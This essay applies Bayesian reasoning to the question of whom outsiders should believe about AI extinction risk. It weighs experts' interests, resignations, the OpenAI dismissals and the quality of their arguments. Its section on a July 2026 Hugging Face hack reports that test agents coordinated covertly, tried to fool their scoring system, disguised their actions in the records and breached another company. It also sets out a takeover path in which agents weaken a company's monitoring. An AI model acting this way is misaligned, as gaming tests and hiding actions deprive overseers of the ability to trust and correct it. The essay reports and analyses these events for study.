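Suppose a disinterested expert would warn of a danger with probability 0.6 if it were real and 0.1 if it weren't. Her warning is six times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises an outsider's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 10% to 40%. Another expert profits from such warnings, so he would give one with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it weren't. His warning is only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises the estimate from 10% to 14%.

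A profit motive weakens an expert's warning about AI risk without making it evidence of safety. Someone who concludes from the motive that there is no danger has overcorrected, because the expert would also have given the warning if the danger were real. At most, the motive justifies returning to the estimate that seemed reasonable before the warning.

Goldman's example of a distorting interest comes from published economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those sponsored by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove that the companies' researchers skewed their results, since companies may have paid only for studies of drugs they expected to do well. The table assumes that both kinds of sponsor studied equally good drugs, half of which were poor value, and uses invented rates that reproduce the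 two real percentages.

| | Nonprofit sponsor | Company sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable conclusions about poor drugs | 70% | 9% |
| Unfavourable conclusions about good drugs | 6% | 1% |
| Unfavourable conclusions overall | 38% | 5% |
| Ratio of an unfavourable conclusion, as evidence that a drug is poor | 11.7 | 9 |
| Ratio of any other conclusion, as evidence that a drug is good | 3.1 | 1.1 |

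Outsiders should heavily discount an expert's claims when they serve the expert's interests, but may not need to discount claims that go against those interests. For example, good news about AI risk from a company-sponsored study is very weak evidence, but bad news from one is nearly as strong as bad news from a nonprofit.

### Experts with reasons to mislead

In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, the philosopher Alexander Guerrero suggests that Goldman and others may understate this problem. He describes "strategic expertise contexts", in which an expert knows far more than a listener, both know it, and their interests differ enough to give the listener some reason for doubt. Patients, voters and people who need a car repaired are often in the listener's position.

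Many philosophers think people may believe what they hear unless they have a special reason not to, as when a stranger gives directions. Guerrero argues that this rule fails in strategic contexts. The expert may know the truth and tell it, but the listener could easily have met one who didn't, and wouldn't have noticed the difference. He cites the tobacco industry's use of expert testimony as one example. The listener therefore needs some positive reason to trust the expert, and Guerrero separates four questions that such a reason might help to answer:

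- Is this person an expert in the subject?
- Is this person more of an expert than a rival?
- Does the expert believe that this is the truest thing they can say about it?
- Is this particular statement likely to be true?

Arguments about motives in the AI dispute are mostly about whether experts are sincere, but an outsider wants to know whether what the experts say is true. Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, could be a completely sincere expert and still be wrong about extinction.

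The usual remedy is to make experts disclose their interests. Guerrero thinks disclosure may be necessary but is far from enough, because almost every expert has something to disclose, whether the motive is money, fame, power, prestige or a wider audience. Disclosure may help people see that one expert has more reason to mislead than another, but customers already know that a mechanic profits from repairs, so they learn nothing from being told. Guerrero adds that a consensus is more reassuring when the experts who share it have different incentives, since no single interest can then explain it.

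### The marketing hypothesis

Some critics say that AI executives talk about doom to advertise their products. A technology that could end the world sounds powerful, so the talk might attract investors and flatter the people who build it. The talk might also lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow, which is Gebru's complaint about regulatory capture.

But frightening talk can also drive away customers and invite restrictions. LeCun, who doesn't want to defend the executives' warnings, considers them terrible marketing. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in early September to ban superintelligence and pause frontier development, with penalties modelled on those for illegal nuclear weapons work. A company that only wanted publicity would be unlikely to encourage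 such a bill. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that Coxon's warning might complicate Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public.

If the warnings were only marketing, executives should be calmer in private than in public. Coxon reported that they are more worried in private, and so did Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes Marks as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff usually own more shares, so they could have more to gain from sounding worried, but that would explain what they say to customers and journalists better than what they say to colleagues.

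Outsiders can also look at estimates from people who have no AI company to promote. Nolan points to the 2022 AI Impacts survey, in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. The figure rose to 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. That is close to Hubinger's "greater than 10 percent", although his figure covers only the next decade. Researchers across the profession gave similar numbers four years earlier, which can't easily be explained by a wish to promote a company.

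SmarterArticles reports that about half of the 2,064 American adults in a mid-September POLITICO poll said AI leaders believe their own warnings.

The evidence is against marketing as a general explanation of the warnings, but executives' interests can still influence the remedies they propose. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all endorsed the slowdown that Amodei proposed in September. A slowdown that the leading companies design themselves would hurt their businesses much less than the ban in the Sanders bill, and it might protect their lead over smaller firms. Outsiders should therefore be more suspicious of the rules executives prefer than of their claims that the danger exists.

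The same goes for reassurance from the companies. Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic say their more powerful models seem better at following users' intentions most of the time. This may be true, but it is also a convenient belief for companies that sell powerful models. The companies' actions are better evidence of how worried they are, and that evidence is mixed. Both took steps to pause training while they investigated the summer's incidents, but OpenAI also told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time.

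### Interests elsewhere in the dispute

Safety researchers depend on donors and employers who take the risk seriously, and demand for their skills rises with public fear. A researcher who concluded that the danger was tiny would be arguing that the world needs fewer safety researchers. This incentive makes a safety researcher's alarm somewhat weaker evidence, though it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, since cancer researchers have the same incentive and cancer is real. A reassuring conclusion from a safety researcher would be stronger evidence, unless the researcher had another reason to reach it. Bengio, for example, has become more hopeful because of his own research, so his hope also supports the importance of his work.

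Researchers who aren't worried have interests too. Some own shares in AI companies, and strict regulation could make those shares less valuable. Huang, who puts the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%, sells chips to AI companies, which would buy fewer in a slowdown. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is pursuing an alternative to language models, so he gains if investors believe language models are a dead end. He also gains if governments leave AI developers alone.

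An outsider can check whether an opinion is older than the interest that supposedly explains it. LeCun called the existential threat ridiculous in 2023, before he founded AMI Labs, so his company can't be the origin of that view. But he then worked for Meta, which also had reason to dislike regulation. Yudkowsky began warning about AI when there was hardly any money or fame in it, so neither easily explains why he started. Present interests could still make both men less willing to reconsider.

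Critics and authors need attention, and confident claims on either side attract more of it than uncertain estimates, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares sell a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Marcus has built an audience by attacking the industry's promises. Outsiders should therefore expect the best-known figures to be more certain than their colleagues.

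Loyalty and reputation can distort judgment as much as money can, and they don't appear on disclosure forms. Coxon, for example, said that at Anthropic there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" that could help to justify pushing ahead. People may also lose friends by changing their minds, whether they are safety researchers who stop worrying about AI or engineers who start. According to SmarterArticles, President Trump has called fears of extinction a hoax, so some Americans may now choose a side out of party loyalty. Anyone who has spent years mocking the danger or warning of it would find it humiliating to admit a mistake.

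### What Jacob Coxon gave up

People who speak against their own interest are harder to dismiss. Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees' shares vest only after six. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he left with none. Other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first, so their shares had presumably vested. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", and he wrote in his post that the fears inside the companies were "not a marketing stunt".

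He still owned shares in OpenAI, which was also preparing to go public, so he could have profited by damaging a rival. But he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which seems unlikely to raise the value of his shares. Fame is a more plausible motive. By the next day his post had more than 115 million views, and the BBC soon interviewed him. Some people would give up a great deal of money for that much attention, although he couldn't have known he would get it.

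Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere but weaker evidence that he was right, since people also give up money for false beliefs. He told the BBC that some colleagues were making contingency plans and had looked at rural property. Such private behaviour would also suggest real fear, though outsiders have only his word for it. They can't tell from any of this whether looking at rural property was a sensible response.

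He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. This admission is easy to believe because it weakened his own case, and saying that it had would have made his resignation more dramatic. It also narrows what his testimony supports, since he was predicting what the pressure to race would make companies do rather than reporting that he had seen it happen.

### Employees who stayed

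Hubinger and Marks backed Coxon publicly but kept their jobs, so they gave up much less. They did risk annoying an employer that was about to sell shares, though the risk may have been small because Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned about safety. Axios noted that Altman and other OpenAI leaders had said only days earlier that AI was entering a frightening, uncontrollable phase. Both men also lead safety teams, which could get more staff and money if people become more worried. Marks said he was speaking for himself, not for Anthropic.

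In his reply, Hubinger said that Anthropic was "trying its best", as Tom's Hardware reported in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. A loyal employee would say that whether or not it was true. He also wrote that the company had no plan yet for solving alignment for superintelligence, that is, for making such systems reliably do what people intend, and that it wasn't clearly on track to get one. This admission deserves much more weight than the reassurance because it was embarrassing for Anthropic and for Hubinger, whose job is alignment.

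Marks's comments are similarly mixed. He wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", which doesn't flatter his field. But a researcher who says a problem is unsolved is also giving a reason to fund his work on it, so Marks's statement is less clearly against his interest than it first appears.

The next day the safety researcher Paul Christiano joined them. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano had written an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016, so he already had a connection to Anthropic's circle. He gave up nothing obvious by speaking, and his reputation rests partly on having taken the danger seriously early.

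### The dismissals at OpenAI

About three weeks after Coxon resigned, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face hack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the testing organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine the hack independently. OpenAI and the dismissed staff disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

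OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired mishandled sensitive information and broke clear policies. The company told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes its statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

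Three researchers fired by OpenAI, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their account in social media posts and in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says she was told it was because she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting, the IT department never removed it although she had asked, and she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details from whatever he shared, and he believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

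Both sides' denials provide almost no evidence. A company preparing to sell shares wouldn't admit to punishing people for raising safety concerns, and people who have just been fired for misconduct rarely agree that they deserved it. An outsider can learn a little more from what the researchers conceded. Wang did open a message she wasn't supposed to see, and the three wrote that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time", so somebody could have broken a rule without realising it. Employers often keep quiet about dismissals for legal reasons, so OpenAI's vagueness doesn't necessarily mean its case is weak.

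The three deny leaking information for an article about whether OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor. They say they had no reason to, because the article undermined their own work with other companies. That makes them less likely to have been the source, but only if their account of that work is right.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can punish a real breach that it would have overlooked in a less troublesome employee. Outsiders don't have enough information to decide. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI has repeatedly denied the researchers' allegations.

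### What silence is worth

Dismissals can discourage other employees from speaking, whatever the real reason for them. The three researchers, who have a grievance, wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Nobody has published a survey of the staff who remain, but the fear would be understandable. If nobody is sure which conduct led to the dismissals, cautious people will avoid anything that resembles it.

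Outsiders can learn less from employees' silence when employees are afraid to speak out. Suppose 20 employees would know about a serious safety problem if there were one, and each would independently speak out with probability 10%. If there were a problem, the chance that all 20 would stay silent is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If there were no problem, they would have nothing to report, so silence would be certain. Silence would therefore lower the odds of a problem about eightfold. Now suppose a dismissal frightens them, and each would speak out with probability only 1%. The chance that all 20 would stay silent about a real problem rises to about 82%, so their silence barely lowers the odds.

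Employees who still speak out after a colleague is dismissed for doing so probably have stronger convictions, since they know the risk. But they may also have been planning to leave anyway or have a grudge, so their willingness to speak doesn't show whether they are right.

Publicity can distort what outsiders hear in the opposite direction. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers are alarmed and 70 aren't. A researcher who thinks everything is fine has little reason to say so, and few reporters would care. If 3 of the alarmed researchers and 1 of the others speak publicly, 75% of the researchers outsiders hear from are alarmed, compared with 30% of all the researchers. If the company frightens those 3 into silence, outsiders hear only from the one who isn't alarmed, so the alarmed share appears to be zero instead of 30%.

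Anonymous surveys and independent inspections depend less on who dares to speak. METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face hack in late August, but outside evaluators can see only what a company lets them see. On 12 September Altman publicly promised outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. Korbak and colleagues fear that OpenAI will use the dismissals as an excuse to limit that access, while OpenAI told NPR that it hasn't abandoned its commitment. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI keeps the commitment by watching what access METR gets.

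### When the motives match

Guerrero also considers ways to give experts a personal stake in being right. When the year 2000 began, the officials responsible for protecting China Southern Airlines from the Y2K bug were on a plane in the air. They could reduce their own danger by doing their jobs well. In the AI dispute, shared danger does little to keep either side honest. Huang and LeCun would die too if AI killed everybody, but a single expert's opinion will rarely decide whether humanity survives, while it can easily affect the expert's income, friends and standing now.

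Both sides have strong motives, and an outsider often can't tell whose are stronger. Suppose Hubinger and LeCun are equally biased. Hubinger would warn of extinction with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it weren't, a ratio of 1.5. LeCun would call the danger imaginary with probability 0.9 if it were imaginary and 0.6 if it were real, a ratio of about 0.67. The two ratios multiply to 1, so an outsider who gave the danger a 10% chance of being real before hearing them should still give it 10%. The result would be the same if both men were disinterested, with ratios of 6 and 1/6. Equal bias weakens each man's testimony without favouring either, so the outsider needs some other reason to prefer one of them.

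## Coherence and the quality of argument

When experts' motives give no reason to prefer either side, an outsider can compare their arguments instead. Outsiders can often notice that an expert has contradicted herself, even if they lack the expertise to judge whether her premises about machine learning are true.

### What an outsider can check

An outsider can ask these questions without knowing whether an expert's premises are true:

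- Do the expert's statements fit together?
- Do the stated reasons justify the expert's level of confidence?
- Do the important terms keep the same meaning throughout?
- Has the expert answered the strongest objection, or only weak ones?
- What does the expert concede?
- What does the expert say would change their mind?

LeCun says AI will be safe if companies engineer it properly. He also told Forlini that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. Both statements can be true, but together they imply that some of today's developers don't meet his condition for safety. He can argue that current AI is too weak for their mistakes to matter much and that progress is slow enough for developers to learn from them, but his reassurance then depends on progress staying gradual.

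Yampolskiy's reasons don't fully support his confidence. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to split the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises and conclusions. On the podcast, Yampolskiy compared controlling a superintelligence permanently to keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more. This suggests that nobody can guarantee safety, but nobody can guarantee that an airliner won't crash either, and most flights land safely. To justify his 99% estimate, he also needs to show that the yearly risk is high. A 4.5% risk every year would mean a 99% chance of catastrophe within a century, while a 0.1% risk every year would mean a chance of about 10%.

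Missing premises like this one are common. Koçak and colleagues found that 76% of the guests' conclusions about AI's risks and effects relied on at least one unstated premise. An outsider can look for missing premises by asking what else would have to be true for the conclusion to follow.

Changes of meaning are harder to spot. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2026), in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, found terms used loosely on both sides. Bengio used "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" interchangeably in a 2023 article. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, did the same with "existential threats" and "long-term risks" when he criticised the focus on them. Someone who shows that AI could kill thousands of people and concludes that it threatens humanity has switched from one risk to another, as has a critic who shows that extinction is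 unlikely and concludes that there is nothing to fear.

These checks can't settle most of the dispute, because two experts can reason consistently from the same facts and still expect opposite futures. Koçak and colleagues sorted the basic disagreements between optimists and pessimists about existential risk and found that about 40% were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, and 19% were about present facts.

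### Dialectical superiority

Outsiders can also look for what Goldman calls dialectical superiority. An expert has it if she answers her rival's points and her rival doesn't answer hers. An outsider can notice this without knowing whether her answers are correct.

An expert who answers an objection quickly and smoothly may have already thought it through. But Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses are just as smooth, so fluency can be mistaken for knowledge. A written exchange is a better test than a live debate because it gives the slower speaker time to think.

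An expert's answer also has to address the objection. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push" and called Amodei "deluded". Neither remark addresses Hinton's argument about subgoals. An alarmed expert who responds to LeCun by pointing out that LeCun runs an AI company hasn't addressed his argument either.

### Why a coherent story can be false

A coherent argument can still be wrong. Suppose 90% of the experts who are right about some question argue coherently, and so do 60% of those who are wrong. Coherence then multiplies the odds that an expert is right by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, while incoherence multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. Finding a contradiction should therefore lower an outsider's trust much more than failing to find one raises it.

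*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a forum post revised in January 2026, complains that much alarmed writing about AI persuades people with stories instead of evidence. One of its examples is a parable from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which alchemists keep trying to make gold although the king will execute anyone who fails. The post's author took the gold to stand for godlike AI, which would make the parable about companies attempting the impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares meant the gold to stand for alignment. The story fits both readings equally well, so it can't be evidence for either. A commenter replied that the post's own attack on the forecasting models in *AI 2027* named no specific fault and was itself a narrative argument.

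Adding detail to a story can make it more convincing even though it makes the story less likely to be true. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, although its story couldn't come true unless the first group's did too.

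Stories about AI can mislead people in the same way. The probabilities in this table are invented, and each one is the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| A company builds superhuman AI by 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| The AI has aims its makers didn't intend | 60% | 30% |
| It hides them until it controls vital systems | 50% | 15% |
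| It uses those systems to kill everyone | 40% | 6% |

Each step makes the story easier to picture, but the probability falls from 50% to 6%. Reassuring stories also become less likely with each added step. Suppose there is a 70% chance that progress is gradual, a 70% chance that companies then notice every serious fault, and a 70% chance that they fix each one in time. The whole story has a 34% chance of being true.

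### When multiplying misleads

The 6% in the table is the chance of one particular story that ends in extinction, so the total risk could be higher. An AI might cause extinction without needing to hide its aims, or a terrorist might use AI to design a disease. If there were four other independent routes to extinction, each with a 6% chance, the total risk would be 1 − 0.94^5, or about 27%. Similarly, a 34% chance for one reassuring story doesn't mean a 66% chance of disaster, because people could survive in other ways.

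People also go wrong by treating linked steps as independent. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives the early stages has probably shown strengths that will help later, so his chance of surviving each stage should rise. With chances of 50%, 70%, 80%, 85%, 90% and 90%, Silver would have reached 19%.

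Yudkowsky has used Silver's estimate to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Almost any claim looks improbable when split into enough steps, partly because people hesitate to give any step a very high chance. Five steps at 90% each give a claim a 59% chance, and ten give it 35%. The warning is sound, but it applies equally to anyone who makes survival look improbable by listing everything that has to go right.

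### An alarmed argument: four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne build one of the clearest alarmed arguments from two premises. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so humanity survives only if at least one is false. The philosophers describe four ways this could happen and a difficulty for each:

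- **Technical plateau:** the science proves too hard. But AI keeps improving, and companies are devoting enormous money and talent to it.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research. But every country and company gains by continuing while others stop.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying people. But AI and people may compete for resources, and people plan to control AI.
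- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. But there are limits to how reliable any safety mechanism can be.

This argument does well on several checks. The philosophers define humanity's failure to survive as extinction, near-extinction, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. Their conclusion covers a few thousand years, so it is much broader than Hubinger's claim about extinction within a decade. They answer the objection that "superintelligence" may not be coherent by pointing out that millions of AIs with human-level ability could be dangerous enough. They concede that doubts about language models may matter for the next few decades, though less for the next few millennia.

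The argument is weakest on how much confidence it can support. The philosophers compare the four possibilities to layers of Swiss cheese, because humanity survives if any one layer blocks the threat. The table shows how reliable each layer would have to be for various levels of risk, assuming all four are equally reliable.

| Chance that AI destroys humanity | Chance that each layer holds if the earlier ones have failed |
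|---|---|
| 0.1% (a generous reading of LeCun's view) | 82% |
| 1% | 68% |
| 6% | 50% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 99% (Yampolskiy's estimate) | 0.25% |

An outsider who finds all four difficulties serious could give each layer a 50% chance of failing and arrive at a 6% chance that all four fail. To reach Yampolskiy's figure, they would have to think each layer was almost certain to fail. LeCun's figure also requires a lot of confidence, especially because the layers could share weaknesses. Competition between companies, for example, could prevent a ban and also make the remaining layers more likely to fail by leaving less time for work on alignment and oversight.

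Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne openly use the survival stories to put the burden of proof on people who aren't worried. But someone could also list everything an AI would have to do to destroy humanity and ask worried experts to defend each step. An outsider should try both approaches, since each makes a different side look speculative.

### A dismissive argument: chances to intervene

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed three popular arguments against worrying about extinction. One is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. They found little evidence of this, and even if it were true, it wouldn't show that extinction was unlikely. Another is that the danger comes from human error. LeCun's explanation of the July hack is close to this argument.

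The argument most relevant to the size of the risk is that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous AI and would need to succeed only once. They could choose not to build it. If they did build it, it would depend on them for energy and computer chips until they had automated the whole economy, so it would have a reason to keep them alive. They could also deny it access to weapons or switch it off.

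Swoboda and colleagues reply that the later chances to stop a dangerous AI are poor. An AI much smarter than people could hack into weapons systems, manipulate its users, or copy itself before anyone switched it off. They think the best chance comes before anyone builds such a system, but developers might not recognise the danger in time, and competition discourages them from stopping. No leading lab joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023.

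This reply is strong on competition but weaker on what a clever AI could do. It defines superintelligence as being far better than people in almost every field, then assumes the AI has whatever ability each escape requires. Building a chip factory takes more than intelligence, so an outsider can fairly ask how long the AI would still need people.

The dismissive argument has its own gap. Its premises show that people could intervene, but reassurance requires that they would.

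### Rival readings of the July 2026 incident

The hack of Hugging Face gave both sides a real event to explain. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws and had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. The intruders accessed several credentials and some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models.

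LeCun calls such incidents "totally preventable" and blames badly designed containment. There is good evidence for this. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but staff decided the test didn't need to stop. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a New York Times report that two employees had told executives the company wasn't monitoring its tests properly. The executives wanted the tests to go ahead as quickly as possible. Marcus blames a greedy company and a passive government. The alert also weakens the argument that people would have many chances to intervene, since staff had one here and didn't use it.

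Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried to. LeCun says they did what they had been asked to do, and Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Stokel-Walker much the same. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. The two sides mean different things by "asked". The agents pursued the kind of goal OpenAI had set, but by means it hadn't authorised.

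Later findings make LeCun's description harder to accept. Ajeya Cotra and other independent investigators learned that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had found a way to communicate, and that 700 of them joined the attack (Cotra 2026, *the hugging face attack surprised me*). Most of those were trying to learn how to fool the test's scoring system. Some agents disguised their actions in the records, and some weren't doing exactly what they were asked to do, because they accepted the risk of failing their own tasks to help the group.

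A reader of Cotra's post suggested that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that it communicated and hid information because doing so helped. This explanation is simpler than "rogue agency" and may be right, but it is also close to what Hinton means by subgoals.

The instrumental convergence argument already implied that capable agents would pursue subgoals nobody had given them, and this incident fits. But it also implies that agents will try to keep themselves running, and several agents ended their runs early after volunteering for the group's experiments. Cotra lists five things she had been very wrong about before the investigation, including the scale of the cooperation and the attempts to manipulate records. This is a valuable concession, and it shows that her view hadn't led her to expect these details.

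LeCun's claim that well-engineered AI is safe also fits the incident, but it would have fitted almost any outcome. He blamed bad design when the agents escaped the test environment, and he could have credited good design if they had stayed inside. Swoboda and colleagues point out that if every accident counts as human error, it is trivially true that people could prevent accidents by avoiding error. Some alarmed experts could likewise have explained away good behavior by saying that the agents were hiding their intentions or weren't yet capable enough to misbehave.

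Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne wrote before the incident that people would be tempted to blame AI accidents on human error. LeCun's response fits their prediction, but this is hardly evidence that he is wrong, because people would also blame human error if it were the cause.

Suppose an outsider thinks such a breakout was 60% likely if capable agents tend to pursue harmful subgoals and 30% likely if they don't. The likelihood ratio is then 2 in favour of harmful subgoals. The ratio for extinction is closer to 1, because extinction would require much more to go wrong. These percentages are guesses made after the event, when it is easy to choose numbers that suit a conclusion.

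Cotra wrote that, compared with known cases of AI cheating from six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The percentage describes how far the incident seemed to go from those cases toward a takeover, not the chance of one. She describes a possible path in which agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, draw in newer models, weaken the company's monitoring, and take control as the company hands them more work. She thinks agents will probably be capable of starting such an operation within six months of her August post. Because this prediction is about capability, it could be right even if no hidden operation is discovered.

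The two views lead to different predictions. If LeCun is right, companies that isolate their tests and monitor agents properly should have few such incidents, even as the agents improve. If Cotra is right, more capable agents should get past defences that stopped earlier ones. For this to be a fair test, LeCun and Cotra would both have to say in advance which defences count as proper and how many failures would change their minds.

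### An hour of argument at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the case that advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

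*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports how likely people thought AI was, before and after the event, to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

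| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall change. That is strong evidence that the audience tended to move upwards, but it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous.

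Newcomers would change their answers most whether the arguments were good or were bad but well presented, because the arguments were new to them and they knew the fewest objections. Only two of the experts changed their answers, perhaps because the others saw flaws in the arguments or had already taken them into account. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll.

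The audience's confidence also rose, most among people who had known only a little about the subject. Their average rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale after about an hour, which left them little time to check what they had heard.

The study can't show whether people responded to the quality of the arguments or to the presentation, because everyone attended the same event. Researchers could separate the two by randomly assigning people to hear either a sound argument or a subtly flawed one, delivered by the same speaker with equal polish. If both groups changed their views equally, the quality of the argument would have made no difference. LeCun might have changed the same audience's views just as much in the opposite direction, but no group in the study heard the opposing case from someone who believed it.

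## Combining the cues into a belief and a decision

An outsider can learn a little about whom to believe from experts' agreement, track records, interests and arguments. They have to combine these cues to form a belief about AI risk, and also consider how bad each kind of mistake would be when deciding what to do. But some philosophers doubt that outsiders can interpret the cues at all.

### Can outsiders judge experts?

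The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, urges his colleagues to give up on the problem that Goldman set. He argues roughly as follows:

1. A cue improves an outsider's belief only if the outsider can apply it reliably.
2. When a dispute persists, it takes expert knowledge of the field to apply any of Goldman's cues reliably.
3. Outsiders don't have that knowledge.
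4. So when a dispute persists, the cues won't reliably improve an outsider's belief.

Levy's controversial claim is that every cue takes expert knowledge to use, and he defends it cue by cue. A well-prepared industry spokesman can outperform a genuine expert in debate. Agreement counts for more when experts are independent, but scientists have to rely on one another, and only someone who knows the field can tell healthy reliance from groupthink. Credentials don't help when both sides have them, and Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported campaigns against climate science. Both sides of that dispute also accuse each other of having financial motives. Track records can be just as hard to judge. Some researchers have linked the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths, but others have found that overall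 death rates tend to fall in recessions. Outsiders can't tell who predicted a recession's effects correctly if experts disagree about what those effects were.

Levy compares outsiders to experts who judge questions in somebody else's field, a practice philosophers call epistemic trespassing. Such experts are usually unreliable, and outsiders have even less training. He also suspects that the disputes that last are the ones in which the cues are hard to read, because the others are settled early.

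He accepts that people use the cues to filter out some bad testimony, but he thinks they are only extending trust they already have. Somebody who trusts universities will trust a professor, just as somebody who trusts a bad source will trust the people it recommends. In the AI dispute, extending trust this way doesn't favour either side, because universities employed both Hinton and LeCun and the same committee gave them the same prize.

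An outsider can use the cues without working out which side is right. A cue is useful if its likelihood ratio is anything other than 1, and an outsider who sometimes misreads it can still learn from it. Suppose a cue points to danger with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it isn't. The table shows how useful this cue is to outsiders who misread it at different rates.

| How often the outsider misreads the cue | Likelihood ratio |
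|---|---|
| Never | 4 |
| 30% of the time | 1.6 |
| 50% of the time | 1 |
| 60% of the time | 0.8 |

Levy is right that an outsider who misreads the cue half the time should ignore it, and so should one whom clever campaigners fool more often than that. But an outsider who misreads it 30% of the time still gets some weak evidence from it, and should use a likelihood ratio close to 1 instead of discarding the cue.

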